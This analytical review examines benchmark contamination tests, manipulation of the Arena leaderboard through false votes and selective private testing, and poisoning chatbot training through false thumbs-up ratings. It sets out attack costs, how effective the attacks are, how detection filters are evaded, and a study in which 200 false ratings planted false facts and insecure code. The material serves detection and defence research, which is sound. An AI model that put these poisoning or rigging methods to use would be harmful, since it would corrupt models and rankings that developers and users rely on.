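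*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) found that GPT-4o solved 52.0% of Java tasks from before its training cutoff but only 32.8% of later ones. In Scala, its success rate fell from 35.8% to 21.6%, while in OCaml and Haskell, two less common languages, it was low throughout and barely changed. The paper takes the falls as a sign of possible contamination. The difference between languages offers some support for this, because if the later tasks had been much harder in general, scores might have fallen in every language. However, the OCaml and Haskell scores had less room to fall, which weakens this evidence.

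### Membership tests that detected dates

An obvious way to confirm a suspicious drop is a membership test, which is meant to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Many of these tests flag text that the model predicts unusually well. Researchers have to check the tests on texts that they know were or weren't in the training data. When that data is secret, they have usually counted texts from before the cutoff as members and texts from after it as non-members. The two groups then differ in age as well as membership, so a test can score well just by recognising old text.

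Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed how serious this problem was in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. They built "blind" classifiers that never consult the model and so cannot detect what it has memorized. The blind classifiers did better than the best published membership tests on all eight datasets they examined. Six of the datasets separated members from non-members by date.

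WikiMIA, one of the most widely used benchmarks for membership tests, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events from 2023 onwards. With false alarms limited to 5% of non-members, the best membership test found 43.2% of the members. Checking whether the latest date in a passage was before 2023 found 52.3%, and a classifier that looked at which words appeared found 94.7%.

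Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, found the same flaw in six datasets, sometimes with much subtler clues. In one collection of books, newer texts tended to have "did not" where older ones had "didn't". In another, from the free e-book library Project Gutenberg, the standard text at the start and end of each file had changed over the years. The books' original publication dates matched well, but a simple program that counted words could still separate the two groups almost perfectly.

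When Meeus and colleagues used datasets that had been split at random before training, both the word counter and the membership tests did no better than guessing on most of them. The tests included five recent ones that had supposedly improved on earlier methods. Much of the apparent success of these tests may therefore have come from date differences. The problem has persisted. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) notes that WikiMIA-24, an updated version of WikiMIA, changed the dates but kept the same collection method.

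Kuditipudi and colleagues' test of training order avoids this problem because it relies on a random shuffle, which is unrelated to the documents' content. When randomized data are not available, Meeus and colleagues suggest borrowing from regression discontinuity, a method that compares cases just on either side of a boundary. A paper published the week before a cutoff should be much more similar to one published the week after than to one published in 2015.

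Even when the gap is narrow, though, text can contain clues to its date. Das and colleagues compared arXiv papers from February and March 2023 and found that those from March were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", which came out that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a term connected with a conference whose submission deadline fell in the same month. Their blind method identified 2.7% of members at a 1% false alarm rate, only slightly more than the 2.5% identified by the best membership test. Narrowing the gap thus removed most, but not all, of the date signal. Comparing questions from just before and just after the cutoff could also improve the test of benchmark scores, provided the cutoff is sharp and there are enough questions close to it.

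Later training can also weaken the traces that membership tests rely on. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) deliberately contaminated models, then trained them further with reinforcement learning on clean examples. After 156 steps, several kinds of detector performed close to chance. A negative result from such a detector is therefore weak evidence that a modern reasoning model is uncontaminated.

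### InteractBench and the shrinking supply of new questions

Newer programming benchmarks also use problem dates to check for contamination. In *InteractBench*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 322 contest problems in which a program must query a judge for information step by step instead of receiving it all at the start. They plan to update the collection twice a year. To look for contamination, they calculated each model's average score on all problems from a given year onwards, then repeated this for later starting years. The average did not change sharply for any of the six models they checked.

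This is mildly reassuring, but the averaging makes a sharp change harder to see. Suppose a benchmark has the same number of problems from each year from 2016 to 2025, and a model solves 50% of the problems from every year up to 2024 but only 20% of those from 2025.

| Problems included | Score for the first year alone | Average score for all included years |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 onwards | 50% | 47% |
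| 2020 onwards | 50% | 45% |
| 2023 onwards | 50% | 40% |
| 2024 onwards | 50% | 35% |
| 2025 only | 20% | 20% |

A 30-point fall between two years becomes a gradual decline that starts years earlier and ends in a 15-point drop. Yearly groups also mix months before a cutoff with months after it. Li and colleagues claim only that no single date seems to drive the scores, and their results don't rule out smaller or more gradual effects of contamination.

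Other recent collections of contest problems include LiveCodeBench Pro, with 584 problems, and LiveOIBench, with 403. They all have too few problems newer than the latest models' cutoffs, because developers keep moving those cutoffs forward. *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review from October 2026, reports stated cutoffs as recent as June 2026 for Anthropic's current models and Grok 4.7, which leaves only a few months of newer problems. At the original LiveCodeBench's rate of about 39 problems a month, four months would supply about 157. Even with a very large set of older problems for comparison, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 4 percentage points, so a real drop of 5 could easily go unnoticed.

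Cutoff dates are also becoming harder to use. *Beyond Passing Tests* found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot. Nemotron 3 Ultra's initial training data end in September 2025, but its later training data run to May 2026, so a problem published in January 2026 falls after the first cutoff but before the second. Scores based on human votes do not need a fixed set of secret questions, but voters can manipulate the scores in other ways.

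### Controls for a sound test

Comparing models with different cutoffs is the best way to separate contamination from difficulty. Suppose one model has a cutoff in March and another in September, and both answer questions from two periods.

| Model | Questions from April to August | Questions from October to December | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff in March | 50% | 42% | 8 points |
| Cutoff in September | 65% | 45% | 20 points |

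The model with the March cutoff should not have seen either set, so its 8-point drop suggests that the autumn questions were harder. The other model dropped 12 points more, which contamination could explain. This assumes that harder questions affect both models equally, which is more plausible if they have similar abilities. Two models could still differ for an unrelated reason, so it would be better to compare several models with each cutoff.

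Models suitable for this comparison can be hard to find. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried to compare 12 models on 11 benchmarks, but for nine of the benchmarks, every model was recent enough to have seen the questions. A larger set of 69 models included some older ones, but they were much weaker than the rest. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, the estimated effect of exposure was positive or negative depending on how they weighted the questions. They got a stable estimate only after choosing a benchmark published in the middle of the range of training cutoffs, with models of similar ability on both sides.

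Testers should also pair each old question with a new one of similar difficulty, from the same site and covering the same kind of task. Human solving rates or contest ratings can help them judge difficulty, but ratings miss some differences, such as the longer test inputs on Codeforces. Testers can further check the match by running models that could not have seen either set of questions.

A tester also needs a method that does not depend on publication dates. Rewording is a good candidate because it compares two versions of the same question. Xiao and Cheng tested it on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. After correcting for the effect of rewording itself, they found that models trained on the test questions scored 18.7 points higher on the original wording. Models trained only on the benchmark's legitimate practice questions showed essentially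 no difference.

On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending to a passage, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded questions because rewording had made them harder. Without the correction, these clean models would have looked as contaminated as the ones trained on the answers. The method also missed models that had trained on the reworded versions, although testing on a third set of entirely new questions revealed them.

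Xiao and Cheng found that switching to reworded questions moved none of 47 public models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, by more than three places in the ranking. A leak that helps every model about equally inflates all the scores but leaves their order unchanged. Leaks may therefore matter less to someone comparing models than to someone who wants to know whether a model can solve 80% of a certain kind of problem.

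Testers can also ask a model for something it should not be able to work out. *Beyond Passing Tests* did this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair faults in real software. Given only the written report of a fault, models named the file containing it with up to 76% accuracy, compared with up to 53% for software outside the benchmark. This suggests that they remember the benchmark's software, though not necessarily the repairs. When a developer publishes its training data, as the makers of Olmo 3 do, testers can search it for the questions.

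## Votes on the Arena leaderboard

Arena avoids leaked questions by having its visitors write them. On this website, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024 (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024) and just over two million votes by that October (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, 2024). A high rank is good publicity for a model, which gives its developer and supporters a reason to cheat.

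*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that the site chooses which two models appear. A dishonest Arena voter therefore can't go straight to the target, as a seller of GitHub stars can with a customer's repository. The voter has to keep submitting prompts until the right model appears, and then recognise it without seeing its name.

### From votes to a ranking

Arena calculates scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors who meet in pairs. It gives each competitor a score ξ and assumes that

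chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

Reward models use the same formula for pairs of answers. If A and B are the only models on the leaderboard and A wins 60 of their 100 votes, A's best-fit score is ln(60/40), or about 0.41, higher than B's. On a chess-style rating scale, that is a lead of about 70 points. Twenty false votes for B would tie them at 60 votes each. If A had instead won 5,050 of 10,000 votes, its lead would be under 4 points, and 100 false votes for B, 1% of the total, would erase it.

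Arena fits the scores of all the models together, so a vote between two models can change the position of a third. If A beats B by three to one and B beats C by two to one, the formula predicts that A would beat C by six to one, even if nobody has compared A with C. Arena also weights each vote to offset how often it shows that pair, so a model doesn't gain merely by appearing more often.

Every score has a margin of error. Arena now publishes each model's rank alongside the best and worst ranks it could have, given those margins. A move from third place to second may therefore be due to chance.

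### How many false votes it would take

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that software can recognize a chosen model from its answers with more than 95% accuracy. They then simulated false votes on a copy of Arena's records of about 1.7 million real votes and counted how many false votes it took to change the ranking.

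| Model | Change in rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o | 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4th to 1st | 1,880 | 120,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The 696 votes equal about 3.5% of the votes Gemini had already received. The figures in the last column are much larger because the simulated attacker votes only when the chosen model seems to have appeared, about once every 65 prompts.

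Huang and colleagues also estimated what such a campaign would cost. If it needs N actions and each account can take at most m of them,

cost = (N / m, rounded up) × price of an account + N × price of an action + cost of the recognition software

Without any protection, an attacker needs only one account, and the only real expense is about $440 for software. Arena has always had some protection, so this was never the actual cost. With a limit of 100 prompts per account, the campaign for Gemini would need 450 accounts. Rejecting repeated prompts would add about $2.20 per prompt, or $99,000 for all 45,000, but it would not work against a model whose answers carry a hidden mark that the attacker can detect.

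Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, used a similar set of 1.7 million past votes, covering 129 models, and found that hundreds of new votes could improve a model's rank. Their method also uses votes between pairs of other models, which makes it more efficient than voting only on the chosen model. In simulations of 20,000 new votes under ideal conditions, it raised the chosen models by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 for the simpler method. Adding as many as 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place.

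Min and colleagues count every comparison in which the cheat takes part, so their "hundreds" should be compared with the 45,000 prompts, not with Huang and colleagues' 696. The model in several of Min and colleagues' detailed tests also started in 92nd place. Low-ranked models usually have fewer votes, which makes them easier to move, so a few hundred votes might be enough to lift such a model but not to change the top of the table.

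Zhao and colleagues studied a smaller public set of 55,000 votes on 64 models. They replaced 10% of the votes with random ones to simulate careless voting. One model fell from 36th to 41st, another rose from 39th to 34th, and a third stayed 21st. When 10% of the votes were malicious instead, the first model rose to 29th and the third to 17th. But with 1% malicious votes in its favour, the third model fell two places, which can only be chance, so small moves in this dataset mean little. Ten per cent is also a far larger share than 696 votes in 1.7 million, or about 0.04%. The result is most relevant to small leaderboards, and it shows that careless voting can distort a ranking.

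Zhao and colleagues also tested the live site. In October 2024, their program submitted 100 prompts and got past the site's bot checks. It voted only for ties, to avoid distorting the ranking. The test shows automated voting was possible then, but a campaign of 45,000 prompts would have given Arena many more chances to detect it.

The weakness persisted after these studies. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), published in November, tested three kinds of manipulation from election theory: voting strategically, choosing which candidates to enter, and choosing the questions. All three could substantially change models' positions in rankings based on Arena's data. The paper used a smaller dataset than the full leaderboard, and larger leaderboards would probably take more false votes to shift, according to the paper.

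### Checking votes against earlier votes

Chiang and colleagues describe a test that compares each user's votes with other people's earlier votes on the same pairs. It identifies users by IP address. For each vote on a pair A and B, the test calculates

p = (1 + number of past votes at least as favourable to B) / (1 + number of past votes on the pair)

If B won 19 of the 99 past votes and the new user prefers B, p is 20/100, or 0.2. A low p means an unusual vote, but one unusual vote is no reason for suspicion. The test therefore combines a user's first j votes into a single number:

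M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_j)

The test flags the user if M passes a limit that rises with the number of votes. If a user's votes all have a p of 0.2, M is 32.2 after ten votes, just below the limit of 35.0 at one of the settings that Chiang and colleagues tried. After 20 votes, M is 64.4 and the limit is 60.4, so the test flags the user. It checks each user at five random points in their first 100 votes, which makes it hard to vote normally only when being checked.

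Oddly, the published formula always gives a vote for A a p of 1, even if nearly everyone else preferred B, so the test detects surprising votes in only one direction.

Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 25 users chosen for meaningless prompts, such as typing "hi" 100 times, and 25 who seemed normal. At the stricter setting, it flagged 13 of the first group and one of the second. So 13 of the 14 flags were correct, but the test missed nearly half of the anomalous users. On a site where only 1% of users were anomalous, only about 12% of flags would be correct at the same error rates. That figure is very rough, because it depends on a single false alarm among 25 users. The trial also provides little evidence about deliberate rigging, since someone promoting a model could write sensible prompts and vote honestly most of the time.

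*SciArena* (2025), a platform where people compare models' answers to questions about scientific literature, adopted the same formula.

Huang and colleagues propose a related test of the overall mix of models a user votes for. It calculates how likely an ordinary user would be to produce that mix, then generates many artificial users who vote with ordinary probabilities. If fewer than 1% of them produce a mix at least as unlikely, the test flags the real user. In simulations, it caught cheats who voted at random when their model was absent, but missed those who followed the public ranking then. Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly inaccurate scores so that anyone who copies them will vote a little differently from honest users, though this also makes the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

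### Repeated votes and unlikely winners

A simpler check looks for long runs of identical votes. With 129 equally common models, any one model appears in about 1.6% of pairs, so a manipulator who abstains until their target appears will abstain about 64 times in a row on average. Min and colleagues simulated a rule that discards a user's next 200 votes after too many identical votes in a row. Even when the rule allowed 100 in a row, it removed 80% of the rise in rank. But a manipulator who varies their votes on the other pairs will avoid it.

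Both of these tests and Arena's own assess users, so a cheat can weaken them by using many accounts. Min and colleagues therefore tried assessing each vote separately. Their filter calculates each model's expected chance of winning from the current scores and discards the vote if a clear favourite loses. For example, a model that leads another by 150 points should win just over 70% of the time, so with the threshold at 70%, the filter would discard every vote for the weaker model.

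This removes honest votes too. In the example, nearly 30% of honest voters prefer the weaker model, and after filtering, the stronger one would appear to win every time. The filter would also discard early evidence that the old scores were wrong. It offers little protection between closely matched models, where neither is a clear favourite and a few false votes matter most. At the strictest setting, Min and colleagues' more efficient campaigns still gained 6 or 7 places, compared with 9 or 10 at the most lenient.

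Most of these checks ignore the clock:

| Check | What it compares | Use of time |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's test of users | A user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs | Keeps a running total, but ignores dates |
| Mix of models | The models a user votes for with an ordinary user's choices | None |
| Repeated votes | A user's consecutive votes with one another | Order only |
| Expected win rate | Each vote with the models' current scores | None |
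| Daily limit | The number of votes from one IP address | Counts votes per day |

None of them can prove that a particular vote is false, because honest people disagree. Chiang and colleagues had experts judge 160 of the comparisons, and the experts agreed with the visitors' votes 73 to 83% of the time. Agreement can be much lower on open-ended questions. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students unlimited time to rate answers to questions such as how to improve the education system, and the students' ratings agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. A user who often disagrees with the majority may just have different taste.

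### What clock times could add

Dates could show whether a model's win rate changed suddenly. If a model that gets 300 votes a day and wins half of them received 696 false votes for it in one day, its win rate would jump to 85%. Spread over 30 days, the same votes would raise it to only about 53.6%. Chance alone moves a daily win rate by about 3 points, so no single day would look strange. Over the whole month, however, chance typically moves the win rate by only half a point, so a rise of 3.6 points would be clear.

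This test needs a stable baseline, which a new model doesn't have. Many models on Arena are fixed versions, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* points out, so their win rates against the same opponents should not change much unless the voters or their questions change. A model's overall win rate can also fall without manipulation when stronger opponents arrive. Voters' standards can rise too, which is what the paper's title refers to. Higher standards would probably affect many models at once, whereas a campaign for one model should mainly affect that model's results.

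Lockstep detection would be harder to use on Arena than on Facebook, because everyone votes on the same few hundred models, and thousands of honest people vote for the leading ones every day.

The unused prompts are a more promising signal because the campaign submits 65 prompts for every vote, although many honest visitors also leave without voting. If the cheat hides this imbalance by voting on every pair, the 45,000 prompts produce 45,000 votes. Arena's totals for January and October 2024 imply an average of about 6,800 votes a day across the whole site, so this would be nearly a week's worth. Spread over six months, the votes would add only about 250 a day and be much easier to miss.

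Only Arena can do most of this work, because it publishes just part of its data and no one else has the full record of prompts, votes and IP addresses.

### Launches and other honest surges

Votes also surge when nobody is cheating. Chiang and colleagues saw spikes whenever Arena added models or updated its leaderboard. These spikes come partly from public interest and partly from how Arena chooses which models to pair. Arena's policy in April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, said that new and leading models might appear more often than others.

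Arena can collect votes on a model before the public knows that the model exists. When Zhao and colleagues tested the live site, 20% of the answers came from two models in the Yi-Lightning family, which was released two days later. They infer that Arena had early access and was collecting votes quickly. An outsider checking the dates later would find a surge of votes before the launch and might mistake it for an organised campaign. A launch is also a good time to cheat, because the model appears more often and has no established win rate to compare against.

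A popular model can also affect other leaderboards. In late August 2025, Google's image model nicknamed "nano-banana" brought many people to the site to make pictures. Some asked for them in a part of the site that could not produce pictures. Arena filtered out those requests on 2 September, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

The changelog also shows how the record of past votes can change. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons between two. It started to count these votes in May and then gradually added those from the previous months. A newer copy of the data would therefore include votes cast in March that were missing from an older copy. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been using. Arena adjusted its calculations for both biases.

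Some changes in the log have no stated reason. On 12 July 2026, for example, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Any sudden change in those scores would come from the choice of dates.

### Bets that settle before a correction

Bettors, as well as developers, might profit from a false ranking. A Reddit discussion archived in March 2025 included an unconfirmed claim that people had rigged Arena votes to win bets on Polymarket, a prediction market. In a note in Huang and colleagues' paper, Arena's team denied knowing of any attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. This is weak evidence against the claim, because a careful campaign could pass the available tests.

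A case from the music business shows that the incentive is real. The Next Web's *Spotify pushes back on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026) reports that US streams of Malcolm Todd's song "Earrings" rose by nearly 70% between 28 and 29 June, taking it from fourth to first on Spotify's daily chart. On Kalshi, another prediction market, people had traded about $3 million on which song would be the most streamed in the US that month. A week earlier, prices had implied only about a 2.5% chance that it would be "Earrings".

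Caleb Davies, a trader who studies Spotify's data to place bets, noticed the jump and put the odds of it happening by chance at one in 77 octillion. If his assumptions are right, those odds rule out ordinary daily variation, but not a popular video that sends half a million people to the song. Spotify had to investigate the streams themselves, and it concluded that bots had produced a large share of them and removed about 500,000.

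Kalshi had already paid out on the inflated figures by the time the chart was corrected, as Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity* also reports. It is still unclear who ran the bots. Consequence's *Kalshi Trader Accuses Others of Manipulating Spotify Charts With Fake Streams*, which summarises a *Wired* investigation, describes the involvement of Kalshi traders as an accusation. There is no suggestion that Todd took part.

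Arena could also delete false votes and recalculate its ranking after a bet had settled. A bettor needs the false ranking to last only until the bet settles, so a short burst of votes is more attractive to a bettor than to a developer who wants a lasting reputation. Investigators can also use the deadline to decide which days to examine most closely. A market could reduce the risk by waiting a week or two before paying out. According to The Next Web, Spotify planned to add checks before it published its charts.

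### Choosing the best of 27 versions

A developer can also raise its score without false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Arena let a few companies test several unreleased versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

The advantage comes partly from luck. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, roughly what 1,000 votes between evenly matched models would give. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points too high. The score of an honest developer who tests only one version has no such upward bias.

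LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that this bias disappears quickly as new votes arrive. The bias does shrink if the early votes become a small part of the total. If the first 1,000 votes make the score 20 points too high and 3,000 unbiased votes follow, the error falls to about 5 points. But the press may already have reported the inflated score on launch day. According to The Decoder, LMArena also defended private testing as a legitimate way to find out which version people prefer. That is reasonable when the versions really differ, because the developer then releases a better model.

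Developers can also gain an advantage by training on Arena data, and new votes would not remove it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. In the paper's experiments, training on even limited extra Arena data improved results by up to 112% in relative terms on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions. Arena's visitors may really prefer a model trained this way, so it would keep its high rank under honest voting even if it is no better at anything else.

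Developers may also test a different version from the one they release. Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena said in an April 2025 statement that Meta should have made this clearer (reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the public version to the site.

Tests for suspicious voting would miss all of this, because real people cast the votes at ordinary times. The dates are still useful because, if luck inflated a model's score during private testing, its score from votes cast after release should be lower. Since September 2025, Arena has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until it has enough votes cast after release. A drop in the score would suggest selection or a change in the model, although the voters and their questions may also change once people know the model is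 out.

### Arena's rules in late 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, still allows developers to test several versions before release. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the leaderboard. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, so a developer cannot withdraw the model because of a poor result. A developer that publishes a score before the model's release must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the tested one, and Arena removes the model if it differs.

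In September 2025, Arena also added a filter that removes the votes of users with statistically unusual voting patterns. Zhao and colleagues had already listed a similar check among Arena's defences in 2024, so it is unclear how much of the filter was new. Arena describes the targets as people who vote arbitrarily, which suggests that the filter was aimed more at careless users than at organised campaigns. Arena's changelog does not include the number of votes removed or the filter's error rate.

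In January 2026, Arena began to apply its other filters more consistently, including one for votes where an answer reveals the model's identity. The rankings changed only slightly, which is mildly reassuring about the kinds of bad vote those filters can detect, but is not evidence about false votes that look normal.

The clearest improvement was to the rules for comparing videos. Members of a community on the chat service Discord could once see and vote on the results of other people's prompts. Arena has since moved these comparisons to its own website, where only the person who wrote the prompt can vote, so nobody can send a crowd of supporters to a particular pair of videos.

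## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used to train chatbots

Ratings inside a chatbot can change the model itself, while votes on Arena change its rank. When someone presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT, the entire conversation may become training data, even if that person has opted out of training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. These ratings are harder to study than Arena's votes because developers rarely publish them.

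### From a click to a new model

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its chatbot on heart reactions, which users leave by holding a finger on an answer. About 0.1% of answers get a heart. The researchers selected a million conversations so that 10% of the answers had one, then trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get a heart, using answers without one as negative examples.

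They then used the reward model to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score. Training also used two other reward models, built from experts' judgements of helpfulness and safety, so that hearts were not the only goal.

Meta then ran a live test that randomly assigned users to one of three versions. The first was trained without using hearts, the second with a small weight on them and the third with a larger weight. With about a million prompts each, the versions received roughly 1,000, 1,097 and 1,280 hearts. The first two differ by fewer than 100 hearts, so a modest number of false ones could affect the choice of which version to release. Random assignment offers some protection, because an attacker's accounts would land in all three groups and their hearts would largely cancel out.

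The account and the time of a rating matter for detection, and both tend to disappear along the way:

| Stage | What the record contains | Account and time |
|---|---|---|
| Click | The rating and the conversation | The service can record both |
| Storage for research and training | The rating and the conversation | Developers often detach the account |
| Training example at Meta | Up to ten turns of conversation, the prompt, the answer, and whether it got a heart | Neither is among the listed contents |
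| Reward model | Parameters learned from all the ratings together | Neither |
| Live test | New ratings for each version | The service can record both again |

Developers separate ratings from users' accounts to protect privacy. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic stores a rated conversation for up to five years but removes the link to the user's ID before using it, and does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google can keep reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

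A developer could run lockstep detection before removing the link between ratings and user IDs, or replace each ID with a random code that stays the same for that user, as LMSYS did when it released Arena votes. The code carries some privacy risk because it links one person's conversations. The time of each rating is less sensitive. A company that deletes data after five years must keep some kind of date, but a date without an hour would not show that forty accounts voted within the same ten minutes.

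### What 200 false ratings did

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could plant a false fact or a bad coding habit in a chatbot. The user can write prompts and rate the answers but cannot write the answers. In the paper's scenario, the user asks the chatbot to pick at random between a normal answer and a harmful one, then gives the harmful one a thumbs-up and the normal one a thumbs-down.

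The researchers simulated this with 2,000 ratings, 200 of them false. They trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on the ratings without a separate reward model. They then asked it to choose between a normal and a harmful answer, and to answer open-ended questions.

| What the false ratings promoted | Harmful choice before training | Harmful choice after training | Effect on open-ended answers |
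|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal called a "wag" | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts | None |
| Fake financial news | 34% | 81% | None |
| Code that skips a security check | Not given | 53% | Insecure code in 60% of answers |

The multiple-choice results are less dramatic than they look. A model choosing at random between two options would pick the harmful one half the time, so 51% may mean only that training had removed the model's preference for the truth. The open-ended questions are closer to normal use, and the false claims appeared in only 16% of answers to them, even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were false.

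The insecure code is more worrying. It worked but did not check that it was connecting to the right website, a flaw that a programmer could easily overlook. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than teaching it a new fact. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only ordinary benchmarks would have seen nothing wrong.

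The number of false ratings mattered more than their share, as Souly and colleagues had found for poisoned documents. With 100 false ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the fake financial news 73% of the time.

The training method may matter too. Most of the results come from KTO, which learns from single ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the researchers reported a figure of 11% for the invented animal. They call the two results comparable, but 11% is much lower than 51% or 65%.

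### How a company's training differs

Hillel and colleagues tested two small open models and acknowledge that they could not evaluate the safeguards in commercial systems. They checked that GPT-5, a much stronger model, would follow the random choice, and it gave the harmful answer 43% of the time, but they could not train it on the resulting ratings.

The experiment also used a much smaller dataset than Meta's, where a hundred false ratings would make up 0.01% of the data, a hundredth of their share in the experiment. The number of false ratings needed stayed nearly constant across the smaller sizes tested, which suggests that dilution alone may not be enough protection, but a pattern found with 10,000 ratings may not hold with a million.

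A separate reward model might also block some attacks. In Meta's process, the chatbot can learn only from answers it writes itself. If it makes a certain false claim in one answer out of 1,000, the claim will appear in about 0.4% of sets of four answers. If it already writes insecure code 20% of the time, 59% of the sets will include an example, so a corrupted reward model could often pick one. This would fit the finding that coding habits are easier to change than facts.

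Meta did little to filter the ratings themselves. Han and colleagues found that the heart model sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request, because users rarely give refusals a heart. Filtering out the examples behind this bias made little difference, so they kept adversarial examples and relied on the safety reward model instead. That model can penalise a dangerous answer, but it might not penalise a false headline about the stock market. The heart model would not help much either, because Han and colleagues found it poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

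A limit on ratings per account, like the one Bursztein recommends for spam reports, would stop the simplest version of the attack. With a limit of five, an attacker would need 40 accounts to submit all 200 false ratings, and those accounts would have to act together, which lockstep detection could detect.

### Whether so few ratings would stand out

False ratings about a single topic probably would not stand out in a count of all ratings. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 ratings a day, including 20 about a particular company's shares. If an attacker adds 200 false ratings about those shares in one day, the total rises by only 2%, but the number about the shares rises from 20 to 220.

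| Time taken | All ratings per day | Ratings about the shares per day |
|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 10,000 | 20 |
| 1 day | 10,200 | 220 |
| 20 days | 10,010 | 30 |
| 200 days | 10,001 | 21 |

Chance alone typically moves a daily total of 10,000 ratings by about 100, and weekends and holidays move it much more, so even the one-day campaign would not stand out in the total. It would be obvious in the count for the shares. The 20-day campaign would also show up in that count, where a cumulative-sum alarm with an allowance of 5 and an alarm level of 50 would go off after about ten days. If the campaign added only one rating a day, it would stay below the allowance.

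Narrow counts can produce many false alarms because there are so many of them. A developer who tracked 10,000 topics, each with a false alarm once in 10,000 days, would get one false alarm a day on average. News would add more, since thousands of people might ask about the company's shares on the afternoon they really did fall by 9%. An invented animal would be easier to catch, because nobody else would be asking about it. The insecure code might be the hardest to catch, because requests for code are common and someone would have to think of counting answers that skip this particular check.

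Checking the answers does not necessarily work better than checking the timing. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that look for unusual reward scores in poisoned preference data for image generators. With false alarms limited to 5% of clean pairs, the detectors found at most 8.6% of the poisoned ones. In a set like that of Hillel and colleagues, a detector with those error rates would catch about 17 of the 200 false ratings and flag 90 honest ones.

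Honest feedback can also look strange. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied comments, such as praise or corrections, that users made to chatbots during conversations. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, partly because users thanked the chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused. In conversations from Arena's site, many of these users were trying to get around a model's safety rules. A cluster of thumbs-up ratings on harmful answers might therefore come from unrelated people who wanted the same kind of answer.

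### Limiting the damage from an attacker who adapts

Some developers update their models repeatedly, so an attacker can watch how the chatbot responds and adjust the next false rating. The ceiling that Bose and colleagues calculate for this kind of attacker does not require anyone to identify the false ratings. Let θ be the model's current parameters, θ′ its parameters after the next example, and ℓ(θ) the damage at θ. For any function λ that one chooses,

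long-run average damage ≤ the largest possible value of E[λ(θ′)] + ℓ(θ) − λ(θ),

where E is the average over whether the next example is honest or false. The largest value covers every possible state of the model and every false example the attacker could submit. The function λ works a little like a bank balance. Each step adds λ(θ′) and subtracts λ(θ), so over a long run the terms cancel except for the first and last, and these hardly affect the average. The difficult part is finding a λ that gives a low ceiling.

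A simple case shows how this works. Suppose a system tracks the average rating of one answer on a scale from −1 to +1, moving 1% of the way towards each new rating. Honest ratings average 0.2, 2% of ratings are false, and the damage is how high the attacker can push the tracked average. With λ(θ) = 100θ, the terms in θ cancel, and what remains is the average incoming rating:

0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.216

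However cleverly the attacker reacts to the system, the tracked average cannot stay above 0.216 in the long run.

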